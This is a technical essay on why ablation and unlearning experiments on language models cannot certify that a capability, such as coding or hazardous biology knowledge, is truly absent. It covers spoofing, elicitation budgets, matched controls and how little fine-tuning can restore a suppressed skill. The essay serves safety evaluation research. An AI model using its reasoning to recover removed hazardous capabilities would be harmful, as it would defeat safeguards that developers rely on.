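# Why ablation evidence cannot certify that a language model lacks a capability

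## What ablation measures and what it means to lack a capability

Ablation means disabling part of a trained neural network and measuring how its behavior changes. Researchers use it on large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, to find out which parts matter for a given skill. Some also hope to use it to remove a skill, such as knowing how to help someone build a biological weapon. In both cases, researchers set to zero the parameters that a scoring method marks as important for the skill, then test the skill again and find that the test score drops sharply.

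Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, zeroed at most 0.5% of the layer weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's score on a standard programming test fell from 62.8% to zero, while zeroing an equal number of other weights left it at 59.8%. They wrote in the caption that the ablation "removes code generation". Someone deciding whether the altered model is safe to release would need to know whether it can still program. The test scores don't settle that without a further argument, and whether one is available depends on what exactly the zeroing does and on what "can" means for a language model.

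### The parts of a language model

A language model takes a text, split into words or pieces of words called *tokens*, and computes a probability for every possible next token. It does this with its *weights*, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that are set in training and stay fixed when the model is used. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers the network computes from a particular text, so they differ from one text to the next.

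The network is a stack of *layers*, usually a few dozen, and each layer has two kinds of component. *Attention heads* carry information between positions in the text, so that the computation at one word can draw on earlier words. *MLP blocks* process each position separately. Each block consists of thousands of *neurons*, and each neuron produces one number from its inputs. Every component adds its output to a running vector, the *residual stream*, and all later components take their input from it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes this stream as a shared communication channel. A change to any component can therefore disturb everything downstream of it.

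The weights are stored in matrices. A matrix stretches or shrinks its input by different factors along perpendicular directions, and these factors are its *singular values*. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model, typically on a much smaller set of texts. *Low-rank fine-tuning* (LoRA) takes less compute because it freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each chosen matrix as the product of two thin matrices. *Unlearning* is training or editing meant to remove particular knowledge or skills while keeping the rest. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares eight unlearning methods applied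 to hazardous biology.

### Ways of disabling a part

An experimenter can disable weights or activations. Zeroing weights produces a new model, which other people can copy, run and train further. Zeroing activations leaves the weights unchanged. The experimenter overwrites the output of a head or a neuron each time the network runs, and stopping the overwriting restores the original model. An experimenter can also cut single connections between components. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) represented GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, as a graph with 11,611 connections and reduced its toxic output by cutting 12 of them.

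Ablation methods differ in the value they use to replace an activation. *Zero ablation* replaces it with zero. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits this method to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 switched off attention heads in BERT, an early Google model, and found that most of its 144 heads contributed little. *Mean ablation* uses the component's average value over a set of texts, and *resample ablation* uses its value on another text chosen at random. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the chosen texts. If every text is a Python program, these methods leave in place whatever the component contributes to all Python programs alike.

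Zero ablation also removes that constant contribution. This makes it more thorough but usually more disruptive, since a component whose output normally stays near a large average may never produce a zero. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns that zero typically lies outside the range of values a network meets in training. But in the small image-recognition networks of *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), replacing outputs with zeros did significantly less damage than replacing them with means.

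How much of the damage comes from the replacement value itself? Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects. *Deletion* is the loss of information about the current text. *Spoofing* is the harm that the replacement does by misleading later layers, either because they now process the text as if it were a different one or because they end up in a state that no training text ever produced. To isolate deletion, Li and Janson search for the constant *a** that does the least harm:

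$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\,\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(X,a),\, M(X))\big]$$

Here M(X) is the intact model's output on text X, M_A(X, a) is the output with component A fixed at *a*, and the loss 𝓛 measures how far apart the two are. No constant carries any information about the text, so any loss that another constant causes beyond that of the optimal constant *a** must be spoofing. Li and Janson compared the optimal constant with zero on a task in which GPT-2 Small has to finish a sentence with the right one of two names. For the median component, the optimal constant caused only 11.1% of the loss that zero ablation caused, so nearly nine tenths of the loss from zero ablation came from the choice of zero and not from the missing information. That figure is for single heads and MLP blocks in a small model and may not hold for millions of scattered weights in a large one, but zeroed weights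 can also feed later layers values that never occurred in training.

### Ways of locating parameters

The commonest scores use gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the model's prediction error changes as that weight changes. Multiplied by the weight itself, it gives an estimate of what zeroing the weight would do:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_i = 0) - \mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx -\,\theta_i \,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i}$$

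Kum and colleagues compute the size of this product for every layer weight, once on code in ten programming languages and once on Wikipedia articles in six natural languages. Their "capability region" consists of the weights that rank in the top k percent for code but not for Wikipedia, with k between 0.1 and 1. This excludes weights that matter for prose but not weights that code shares with, say, arithmetic, and they describe their regions as code-biased rather than code-exclusive. The estimate is also reliable only for small changes, not for zeroing tens of millions of weights at once, so the score is used to pick candidates and the ablation tests them. A related score in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) picks out far fewer weights, at most 6,665 in a layer of 224 million.

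Other methods compare activations. The experimenter takes a text on which the model shows the behavior, alters it minimally so that the right answer changes, and copies one component's activation from the run on the altered text into the run on the original. If the output shifts, the component matters. Doing this for every component separately is slow, so Li and Subramani use an approximation that multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the output measure, averaged over points on the straight line between the two inputs. They also ran a second method that replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. For the same task, only 23% of the heads and MLP blocks selected by at least one method were selected by both, so which parts an experimenter locates depends on the method.

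Spectral methods need no texts at all, only the weights. Take an m by n matrix whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance s². A result from random matrix theory, the Marchenko-Pastur law, says that for large matrices (with extreme entries rare enough) nearly all the squared singular values stay below

$$\lambda_+ \approx s^2\,(\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{n})^2$$

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, give the same edge for the singular values themselves as s√n(1 + √(m/n)). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix this is s(64 + 64), so no singular value should be much larger than 128s. Training starts from random weights, which obey the law, so a singular value beyond the edge, called a *spectral outlier*, is a sign that training has built some structure there. To ablate outliers, the experimenter factors the matrix as W = USVᵀ, where S holds the singular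 values, sets the chosen entries of S to zero and multiplies the factors together again. This generally changes entries throughout W but sets hardly any of them to zero.

The edge is a weaker guide than the formula suggests, because s² has to be estimated from the trained matrix, which is no longer random. Using one such estimate, *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) counts about 1,519 of the 4,096 singular values, more than a third, as outliers in an average query matrix of LLaMA-2-7B (one of the matrices that control attention). The values below the edge are not all noise, either. Staats and colleagues removed singular values in groups of a tenth and found that in some matrices the smallest tenth mattered more for perplexity than the middle ones. Dewage and colleagues treat the threshold only as a diagnostic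 proxy.

### The tests

Most of the evidence on ablation and unlearning comes from a handful of benchmarks. A model is at floor level if it scores zero on HumanEval or 25% on MMLU, since random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions earns a quarter of the points.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Write short Python functions that pass automatic tests (164 problems) | 0% |
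| GSM8K | Solve grade-school math word problems | about 0% |
| HellaSwag | Pick the sensible continuation of an everyday scene | 25% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects | 25% |
| WMDP-Bio | Answer multiple-choice questions on biology that could help in making weapons | 25% |

### Capability relative to a budget

A language model's score on a problem often changes when the tester rewrites the prompt, adds a few worked examples, or samples a hundred answers and keeps the best. Light fine-tuning can change the score further. Such methods are called *elicitation*, and a definition of capability has to specify how much elicitation to allow.

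One option is to define a capability by average performance. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if a model's mean performance over a range of questions and prompts stays clearly above a baseline. It then distinguishes *latent* capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from *absent* ones, which require training. An average helps predict how a product will behave, but it is the wrong measure of what a determined user could get out of the model. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) therefore separates average performance from the upper bound that a system can reach. Treating capabilities that require training as absent is also a problem, because a very small amount of training can be enough to bring out something the model learned long before.

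It is cleaner to put all of this into a budget B, which fixes how much data, how many training steps, how much computation and what access to the model a tester may use. Let 𝓔_B be the set of all elicitation procedures that B allows, and let score(e, M) be the result on a fixed task when the tester applies procedure e to model M. The capability of M under B is then the best result that any of these procedures reaches:

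$$C_B(M) = \max_{e \,\in\, \mathcal{E}_B} \; \text{score}(e, M)$$

A larger budget allows every procedure that a smaller one does, so C_B(M) never falls as B grows. If B has no limit, absence has no meaning, because the tester could train the model on the task from scratch. There is also no natural place to set a limit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, ties the budget to the effort that a motivated bad actor would make, but describes the appropriate amount of elicitation as an open question.

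Now take the usual test of an ablated model M′. Kum and colleagues give it each HumanEval problem once and accept the single answer that results from always choosing the most probable token. That is one procedure, e₀, and since a maximum is at least as large as any of its members,

$$\text{score}(e_0, M') \;\le\; C_B(M')$$

The test gives a lower bound on the capability. A claim of absence needs an upper bound showing that C_B(M′) is no higher than some baseline τ, such as the score from guessing, and therefore that *every* procedure within the budget fails. A score of zero is the least informative lower bound, because no score can be lower. If the 164 problems are a random sample of their kind, zero successes are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 1.8% even for e₀.

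The same asymmetry applies to safety testing in general. Che and colleagues point out that the worst behavior testers find by trying inputs is only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce, and that nobody can try every input, because there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe.

### Necessity, storage and absence

Reports of a successful ablation tend to treat three claims as one. The necessity claim is that the intact network needed the located parameters to produce the behavior. The storage claim is that those parameters stored the capability. The absence claim is that the altered model no longer has the capability.

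A toy model shows that a component can be necessary for a capability without storing it. Suppose that g(x) is a long computation that gives every possible next token a score, and that it contains everything the model has learned about programming. The model multiplies these scores by a single weight *a*, equal to 1, and outputs the token with the highest result. Setting *a* to zero makes all tokens tie, whatever the prompt, so the model's programming score drops to nothing. The weight *a* was therefore necessary, but all the programming knowledge is still intact in g. Whether the altered model lacks the capability depends on the budget B. If B allows only prompting, the model lacks it, since no prompt can break the tie. But if B allows a single training step on a few correct programs, that step will raise *a* slightly above zero and restore the original ranking of the tokens. A component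 can also store a capability without being necessary for it, as in a network that has two full copies of g and can work without either one.

Ablation addresses the necessity claim directly, provided that the experimenter also measures how much harm an arbitrary deletion of the same size would do. This is the purpose of a *matched control*. Kum and colleagues zero other weights, equal in number within each matrix and similar in magnitude. Li and Subramani disable randomly chosen components of the same types, and turn the comparison into a number:

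$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy with control ablated} - \text{accuracy with located part ablated}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

For the programming result at the start of this section, the value is (59.8 − 0)/62.8, or about 0.95, which is very strong evidence of necessity under zero ablation. The qualification "under zero ablation" is needed because of spoofing. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which relies on zero ablation of attention heads, treats a large drop "only as evidence of necessity under complete removal".

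A high value gives the storage claim only weak, indirect support. A part can be necessary for a skill because it is necessary for nearly everything. When Li and Subramani ablated whole heads and MLP blocks, the parts located for one task mattered about as much for the others. Li and colleagues describe searching GPT-2 for a cut through the circuit behind a behavior. A narrow cut can stop everything that flows through it while leaving everything upstream unchanged, so they write that they "seek to break behaviors as opposed to erasing information".

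An ablation experiment compares two models under one procedure, score(e₀, M) against score(e₀, M′), but a claim that a capability is absent is about one model, M′, under every procedure in a budget. Kum and colleagues conclude only that their regions are "causally effective intervention targets", which is a claim about necessity, and their controls support it well. Showing that M′ cannot program would also require showing that no other prompt, no larger number of attempts and no permitted amount of retraining brings the score back up.

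## Experiments in which removing located parameters makes a capability collapse

An ablation experiment provides the best evidence that a skill was removed when that skill fails, most others survive, and an equally large deletion elsewhere in the network does little harm. The coding experiments of Kum and colleagues come closest to meeting these conditions. Other researchers have deleted singular values or trained a small edit to suppress a skill, and they also report large effects, but the quality of their controls varies widely.

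### Finding and zeroing the weights for code

To score a weight, Kum and colleagues add up its gradient over all the texts in one programming language, multiply the sum by the weight and take the absolute value. They then add up the results for all ten languages:

$$I_{\mathcal{C}}(\theta_i) = \sum_{d \,\in\, \mathcal{C}} \left|\; \theta_i \sum_{x \in d} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta_i} \;\right|$$

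Here d is one language in the code collection 𝒞 and x is one text in that language. Because the absolute value is outside the inner sum, opposite effects cancel within a language but not between languages. A weight therefore scores high if zeroing it would consistently raise or consistently lower the loss on programs in at least one language. So the top of the ranking may include weights whose removal would, by this estimate, improve the model's predictions.

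Kum and colleagues left Python out of the ten languages because HumanEval consists of Python problems. This strengthens their result, since a collapse on HumanEval can't come from picking weights that fit Python text. The weights have to matter for something that Python shares with other languages.

Kum and colleagues subtract the weights that also rank in the top k percent for Wikipedia articles. At k = 0.5%, this leaves about 23.7 million weights in the region in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or 0.3% of the model. The subtraction is fairly crude, because a weight that just makes the top 0.5% for code and just misses it for Wikipedia stays in the region, even though it may matter almost as much for prose as for code.

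The ranking covers all layers at once, so some matrices contribute many weights to the region and others few. The matched control has the same number of weights from each matrix, with similar magnitudes, but none from the region. If zeroing the region does more harm than zeroing the control, the reason can't be the number of weights, their magnitude or which matrices they are in.

The table gives their scores, in percent, for three models at k = 0.5%. The last column applies Li and Subramani's necessity formula, which divides the gap between the control and region scores by the intact score.

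| Model | Test | Intact | Control zeroed | Region zeroed | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | HumanEval (code) | 62.8 | 59.8 | 0.0 | 0.95 |
| | GSM8K (math) | 81.5 | 74.5 | 18.0 | 0.69 |
| | HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 78.6 | 77.8 | 68.4 | 0.12 |
| Mistral-7B | HumanEval | 38.4 | 32.3 | 0.0 | 0.84 |
| | GSM8K | 54.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 0.13 |
| | HellaSwag | 82.4 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 0.00 |
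| Llama-3.2-3B | HumanEval | 48.8 | 47.0 | 0.0 | 0.96 |
| | GSM8K | 68.5 | 63.5 | 55.5 | 0.12 |
| | HellaSwag | 69.2 | 66.6 | 67.4 | −0.01 |

With the region zeroed, all three models fail every HumanEval problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, the region is not exclusive to code, because the math score also falls from 81.5% to 18.0%. The two other models are better evidence for a region that matters mainly for code, because zeroing it lowers their math scores only seven or eight points more than zeroing the control does. Even that gap may be noise. Kum and colleagues ran each condition once, and Mistral's math score with the control zeroed goes from 43.5% to 52.0%, 39.0% and 34.5% as k rises from 0.1% to 1%. A test whose scores vary this much between similar deletions can't resolve a seven-point difference. The differences on HumanEval are far too large to be noise of this kind.

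### Could general damage explain the collapse?

Kum and colleagues matched the control to the region by the number and size of its weights, but they chose the region's weights because the model's predictions are sensitive to them, and chose the control's without regard to sensitivity. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the region raises perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.29 to 15.25, while zeroing the control raises it only to 9.43. Zeroing the region therefore makes the model worse at language in general, and perhaps any network damaged that badly would fail at programming.

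The results for smaller regions help to answer this. At k = 0.1%, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity is 15.48, slightly worse than at 0.5%, but the model still solves 28.7% of the HumanEval problems. At 0.25% it solves 3.7%, and at 0.5% none. Perplexity hardly changes over this range, so the damage it measures can't account for the loss of the last 28.7 points, though it could account for some of the first 34. Mistral is again the clearer case, because its perplexity rises only from 6.26 to 7.84 and its HellaSwag score drops by less than two points.

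A stricter control would be to zero weights that matter for some skill other than programming until perplexity rises as much as it does when the code region is zeroed, and then run HumanEval. Kum and colleagues report no such control. They do check for what they call global collapse, a severe loss of general language ability, and find it in none of their conditions, but the model could still be substantially weakened.

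Larger control deletions also do more harm. At k = 1%, zeroing the control in Llama-3.1-8B lowers HumanEval to 47.0%, a quarter below the intact score. In Mistral after full fine-tuning, where the intact score is only 25.6%, zeroing the region never brings the score all the way to zero. At k = 1% the score is 0.6%, compared with 16.5% when the control is zeroed. In both cases, zeroing the region still lowers the score more than zeroing the control. In the three original models, before any fine-tuning, this difference is largest at k = 0.25% or 0.5%.

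### Zeroing the same weights in adapted models

Companies rarely deploy a model with exactly the weights that came out of training. They may *quantize* it (store the weights at lower precision), *prune* it (set the less useful weights to zero), or fine-tune it for their own purposes. Kum and colleagues tested whether a region found in the original model is still the right one to zero after such changes. They applied three quantization methods, three pruning methods and LoRA to each of the three models, producing 21 adapted models.

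For quantization and pruning, they find the region in the original model, compress the model to 4-bit weights or prune 30% of its weights, and then zero the weights at the region's original positions. For the LoRA comparison, they fine-tune one copy of the model in full and another with LoRA, using the same 500 general instruction-following examples. They then locate the region in the first copy and zero it in the second. This compares two separately trained descendants of one model rather than one model before and after training.

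Zeroing the old region reduces HumanEval scores to zero or nearly zero in all 21 adapted models. Mistral with LoRA keeps the most, a little under a tenth of its score. Zeroing the matched controls instead leaves the models with between 60.9% and 115% of their scores (above 100% means the score went up).

They also repeated the search on each adapted model. The new region contained a median of about 60% of the old one (range 22.4% to 73.0%). Sampling noise explains little of this difference, because repeating the search on an unchanged model with different texts recovers at least 92.7% of the region on average. Adaptation therefore changes which weights rank highest, but zeroing the weights on the old list still has about the same effect as before.

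To see why, Kum and colleagues split the weights into three groups and zeroed each separately. *Shared* weights are in both the old and the new region, *lost* weights only in the old one, and *new* weights only in the new one. Zeroing the shared weights caused the largest drop in 20 of the 21 models, sometimes even when they were the smallest group. For example, in Llama-3.2-3B quantized with GPTQ, the score fell from 48.8% to 0.6% without the 4.2 million shared weights, to 18.9% without the 6.1 million lost ones, and to 33.5% without the 5.8 million new ones. But zeroing the shared weights alone brought the score to exactly zero in only 4 of the 21 models.

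The one exception is the most informative case. When Kum and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B by simply removing its smallest weights, the old and new regions had little in common, and each of the three groups turned out to matter a great deal:

| Group zeroed in the pruned model | Weights (millions) | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.0% |
| Shared | 5.3 | 22.6% |
| Lost | 18.4 | 13.4% |
| New | 14.9 | 6.1% |

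The lost weights no longer make the importance ranking in the pruned model, but removing them leaves the model with only a quarter of its score. The ranking therefore misses weights that the model needs for code. Removing any one of three sets with no weights in common can cut the score by more than half, so a set can be necessary without being the only place where programming ability is located. However, the sets differ in size, and Kum and colleagues ran no matched controls for this part of the experiment, so some of the damage may reflect how many weights they removed.

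### The order of training and zeroing

The paper's title calls the regions "functionally persistent", which a hasty reader could take to mean that the loss of coding ability persists through later training. The experiments don't test that. Write T for an adaptation such as fine-tuning and A for zeroing the region. Kum and colleagues measure

$$\text{score}\big(e_0,\; A(T(M))\big)$$

where the model is adapted first and loses its weights afterwards. Someone who wants to know whether the deletion lasts needs the opposite order:

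$$\text{score}\big(e_0,\; T(A(M))\big)$$

The two measures can differ completely. Take the toy model from the previous section, in which a single weight *a* multiplies the output of an intact programming computation. Fine-tuning on general text would leave *a* close to 1, so zeroing it afterwards would still stop all programming. By the first measure, the region {*a*} is perfectly persistent. But if the experimenter zeroes *a* first and then trains for one step on a few programs, the skill comes back, which the first measure does not detect.

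Kum and colleagues' results on 21 adapted models suggest that someone who wants to intervene on a deployed model can usually reuse a map made from the original. They report no retraining of any model after ablation, so the 21 models are not failed attempts to restore a deleted skill.

### Deleting the outlying singular values

Dewage and colleagues report an even more complete collapse, but it is much weaker evidence about any particular skill. They set to zero every spectral outlier in the four attention matrices of each layer of Mistral-7B, 112,458 singular values in all. The query and key matrices determine which earlier words an attention head draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what the head passes along.

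MMLU fell from 62.7% to 26.9% and HellaSwag from 81.4% to 25.6%, both close to the score from guessing. PIQA, which asks the model to choose the more sensible of two ways to do a physical task, fell from 82.3% to 50.8%, where guessing earns 50%. The altered model failed every test, so the results show that the network depends on its outliers but don't connect them to knowledge, common sense or any other single capability.

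The deletion was also so large that it would be surprising if the network still worked. The outliers make up about a third of all the singular values in these matrices. Measured by energy, the sum of the squared singular values (which equals the sum of the squared weights), they make up 87.5% of the average query matrix, 84.6% of the output matrix, 74.7% of the key matrix and 43.6% of the value matrix.

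A good control would remove the same energy from the same model in some other way. Dewage and colleagues instead compare the result with deletions of bulk singular values, those below the Marchenko-Pastur edge, in two other models. In LLaMA-2-7B they deleted 186,273 randomly chosen bulk values, as many as that model has outliers. The model's HellaSwag score fell only from 76.0% to 71.0%. But the entire bulk holds 12% to 21% of the energy in this model's attention matrices, so this deletion removed far less energy than deleting the outliers would have. They never ran both kinds of deletion across all the attention matrices of the same model.

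The bulk deletion also did harm. It lowered LLaMA-2-7B's MMLU score from 45.8% to 32.9%, a loss of more than 60% of its margin over guessing. In LLaMA-3-8B, a much smaller bulk deletion from the value matrices alone eliminated the whole margin. Dewage and colleagues cautiously call the outliers a "dominant" rather than an exclusive part of what the model has learned, and they note that a fuller study would average over several random choices of bulk values.

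### A spectral deletion with matched controls

Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, deleted far less and used much better controls. Their main intervention changes only the query and key matrices in 9 to 12 layers of each model. They chose the layers from the weights alone, before looking at any test score, so they could not search for the layers with the largest effect. In every attention head in these layers, they deleted the top 1% of singular directions, which means two directions in a head with 128.

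Two directions out of 128 sounds like a small change, but the top 1% holds between 30.9% and 41.3% of the energy, depending on the model. Any fair control has to change the matrix by the same amount. Shihab and colleagues write the deleted part as U_T Σ_T V_Tᵀ, where Σ_T holds the top singular values and U_T and V_T their directions, and compare

$$W_{\text{deleted}} = W - U_T \Sigma_T V_T^{\top} \qquad \text{with} \qquad W_{\text{control}} = W - P\,\Sigma_T\, Q^{\top}$$

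in which P and Q are random perpendicular directions. The two changes have identical singular values and so identical energy. They differ only in where they point. Shihab and colleagues made five random draws of P and Q for each comparison and averaged the scores.

The experiment covered four models and five benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU with written-out reasoning, and collections of science questions, reading comprehension and hard reasoning puzzles. Across these 20 combinations, the altered models kept between 42.1% and 89.2% of their original scores, so none collapsed to zero. Deleting the learned directions lowered scores more than the average control did in all 20, and in 18 the difference stayed statistically significant after a correction for running 20 tests.

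The damage also grows steadily as the top singular values are made smaller. Shrinking them to 75%, 50% and 25% of their size in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the GSM8K score from 57.8% to 53.9%, 46.8% and 38.6%, and deleting them lowered it to 32.7%. This gradual decline makes it less likely that the effect is an artifact of setting values to exactly zero.

Shihab and colleagues tried several other changes to the same model, and together the results are more revealing than the main comparison. The scores below are averages over the five benchmarks.

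| Change to the query and key matrices | Top learned directions | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| None | kept | 57.9 |
| Delete the top 1% of directions | removed | 35.1 |
| Subtract a random change with the same singular values | kept | 54.8 |
| Swap the top directions for random ones of equal strength | removed | 50.9 |
| Disturb only the other directions, matching the size of the activations | kept | 54.4 |
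| Delete the weakest directions, equal in number | kept | 57.3 |

In the fourth row, they replace the top learned directions with random ones that have the same singular values. This lowers performance by 7.0 points, while the random change in the third row lowers it by only 3.1. They take this as evidence that the learned orientation matters, which is a fair reading of those two rows. But deleting the learned directions without replacing them lowers performance by 22.8 points. The swap removes those directions just as thoroughly, and random directions can't restore whatever information the learned ones carried. If losing that information were the main cause of the damage, the swap should have hurt performance at least as much as the deletion.

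So about two thirds of the loss from plain deletion seems to have some other cause. That would fit Li and Janson's finding that an ablation can do most of its harm by spoofing later layers. The fifth row is evidence against the obvious explanation, at least in its simple form, that deleting the strongest directions does this damage by changing the overall size of the attention scores. In that row, Shihab and colleagues reproduced the changed size of the activations and the spread of the attention scores without touching the top directions, and the model lost only 3.5 points. Perhaps the damage occurs only when the top directions are removed and the size of the scores also changes. The exact proportions are uncertain because the comparison comes from a single model and the paper gives the mean loss from the main deletion as 22.8 points in one table and 19.5 in another.

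Shihab and colleagues also examined the models' errors on 400 problems. The share of answers that attached a number to the wrong person or thing rose from 12% to 33%. In the affected heads, attention spread more evenly over the text, and the share going to the relevant words fell by 18 percentage points. A head that struggles to pick out the right word would plausibly produce such errors, but the researchers call this chain of measurements descriptive, not causal.

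The damage extends beyond reasoning. Perplexity barely changes, and the score on an instruction-following test drops only from 71.4% to 67.9%, but the score on a test of tracking who or what a word refers to over a long text falls from 73.6% to 61.8%. Shihab and colleagues therefore write that the intervention is not "reasoning-only". They restrict their conclusions to the models, layers, tasks and controls they tried, and say they have not shown that the chosen directions are the only ones that matter.

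### Training an edit to suppress a skill

All these experiments first locate parameters and then delete them. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, reverse the procedure. They train an edit to suppress a skill and then look at where in the network the edit ended up. The edit is a LoRA correction of rank 2, meaning that it can change each matrix along only two directions. For every question x they take a correct answer y⁺ and a wrong answer y⁻ and train the edit to lower

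$$\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

with penalties for large edits and for changing what the network computes on ordinary text. The aim is a model that finds the two answers equally likely.

Separate edits for each of 24 tasks lowered a one-billion-parameter Llama model's average accuracy on those tasks from 67.5% to 41.6%. Some of the edits look precise. Translation accuracy fell from 82.5% to 57.5% and arithmetic from 100% to 0%, while perplexity and the average score on the other tasks stayed about the same. The edit against language generation did broader damage, raising perplexity from 11 to 51, and the one against spatial reasoning didn't work at all.

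The 0% score on arithmetic is misleading evidence that the model lost the capability. Fu and colleagues count an answer as correct if the model gives the right answer, y⁺, a higher probability than the wrong answer, y⁻. A model that could no longer tell the two apart would be right about half the time. A score of 0% means that the edited model preferred the wrong answer on every question, which it could do only if it still distinguished right answers from wrong ones or if the wrong answers happened to share some superficial feature. The training objective allows this because it keeps falling after y⁻ becomes more probable than y⁺. The edit seems to have reversed how the model uses its arithmetic ability rather than removed that ability.

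Fu and colleagues compare their trained edits with eight standard methods of locating components, adding noise to the ten components each method ranks highest. The noise does far more general damage. On a task of completing sentences with the right name, it raises perplexity to as much as 210 with one of these methods, while the trained edit leaves perplexity at about 11. This is good evidence that training finds a less destructive way to suppress a skill. But the comparison doesn't include a random edit of the same size and rank, so it isn't a control of the kind that Kum or Shihab and colleagues use.

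A trained edit also supports a weaker conclusion about location. If an optimizer searches all the small changes to a network and finds one that spoils a skill, this shows how easily the skill can be spoiled, but it doesn't show that the skill is small or is located where the edit is largest. Fu and colleagues allow for this, saying that two directions are enough to disable most capabilities but may not be the unique or minimal representation of them.

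### What the best-controlled result licenses

For a single skill, the strongest evidence comes from zeroing the code region in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. The coding score falls to zero, while scores on other tests stay close to those of controls matched for the number, size and placement of the weights. This strongly supports the claim that these two networks, with all other weights unchanged, need the region's weights to pass HumanEval.

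Each qualification in that claim reflects something the experiment held fixed. Kum and colleagues froze all the other weights, so the result doesn't cover what the network could do if further training adjusted them. They used one elicitation procedure and one programming benchmark, which asks for complete functions that run without error. They don't report testing whether the altered models can still find a bug, explain what a program does or choose the better of two solutions. These tasks draw on knowledge of programming but don't require writing a whole function correctly.

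## How a score can fall to zero while the learned content remains

When a model stops solving programming problems after an ablation, the ablation may have erased its programming knowledge from the weights (*lost content*). Or the remaining weights may still hold the knowledge, but the network no longer uses it in its answers (*lost access*). The ablation may also have caused *general damage*, leaving the network so bad at producing text that it would fail almost any test. All three can give a score of zero on HumanEval, but only lost content means that what the model had learned is gone.

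### One gain and a thousand facts

A small network shows how alike lost access and lost content can look from outside. Suppose that it has learned 1,000 unrelated facts and answers questions by computing

$$y = g \cdot W x$$

The input x is a list of 1,000 numbers, with a 1 in the position of the question and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying W by x therefore picks out one column of W. Column i holds tᵢ, the correct answer to question i, as a vector of length 1. The model multiplies every answer by the same number, the *gain* g, which equals 1, before outputting it.

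Setting either g or all of W to zero makes y zero for every question. The network with g set to zero still holds all 1,000 facts, while the one with W set to zero holds none. But the two networks give identical outputs on every possible input, so they can't be distinguished by any prompt, benchmark or number of repeated attempts.

A single training example is enough to separate them. Suppose that an experimenter trains each network on question i with the loss 𝓛 = ½‖y − tᵢ‖². The gradients are

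$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial g} = (y - t_i)\cdot Wx \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = g\,(y - t_i)\,x^{\top}$$

and one step of gradient descent with step size 1 has these effects:

| | g = 0, W intact | W = 0, g intact |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for g | −1 | 0 |
| Gradient for W | 0 | −tᵢxᵀ, which is zero outside column i |
| What the step changes | g goes from 0 to 1 | column i goes from 0 to tᵢ |
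| Facts the network answers afterwards | 1,000 | 1 |

The example contains only one fact, but it restores all the facts in the first network because it repairs the only broken part. In the second network, the other 999 columns stay empty until the experimenter teaches each fact again.

If the budget allows only prompts, C_B is zero for both networks. If it also allows one training example, C_B is 100% for the first network and 0.1% for the second.

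The contrast is this sharp only because the facts are unrelated. Programming skills overlap, so a network that had lost them might regain many from a few examples. Relearning speed is therefore useful evidence only when compared with that of a network that never had the skill. A real model may also have many broken gains instead of one, and repairing them all would take more than one example.

### General damage

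*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) contains a clear case of general damage. LLaDA-8B is a language model that fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. One channel of its residual stream has an activation up to five times as large as the next largest, at every position in the text. When the researchers removed this channel, the model responded to every prompt with loops of repeated tokens. It failed the math problems in GSM8K, but this isn't evidence that the channel contained arithmetic, because the model couldn't have answered questions on any other subject either.

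Milder damage is harder to recognize because it affects some tests more than others. A HumanEval answer is a whole program, which one wrong token can stop from running, while a multiple-choice question requires a single decision. Suppose an ablation lowers the chance of getting each token right from 99.9% to 97%, and errors are independent. A single decision becomes only slightly less reliable, but the chance of writing a 100-token program without an error falls from about 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰) to about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰). The resulting scores make it look as if the model has lost only its ability to program.

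Something similar may explain a result in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025). In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only a few of many alternative sub-networks, called experts. Removing certain experts lowers output quality in general, and particularly in mathematical reasoning. A model that had become slightly less reliable at every step would fail first at long chains of reasoning, so this result need not mean that the removed experts specialize in mathematics.

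### Activations outside the trained range

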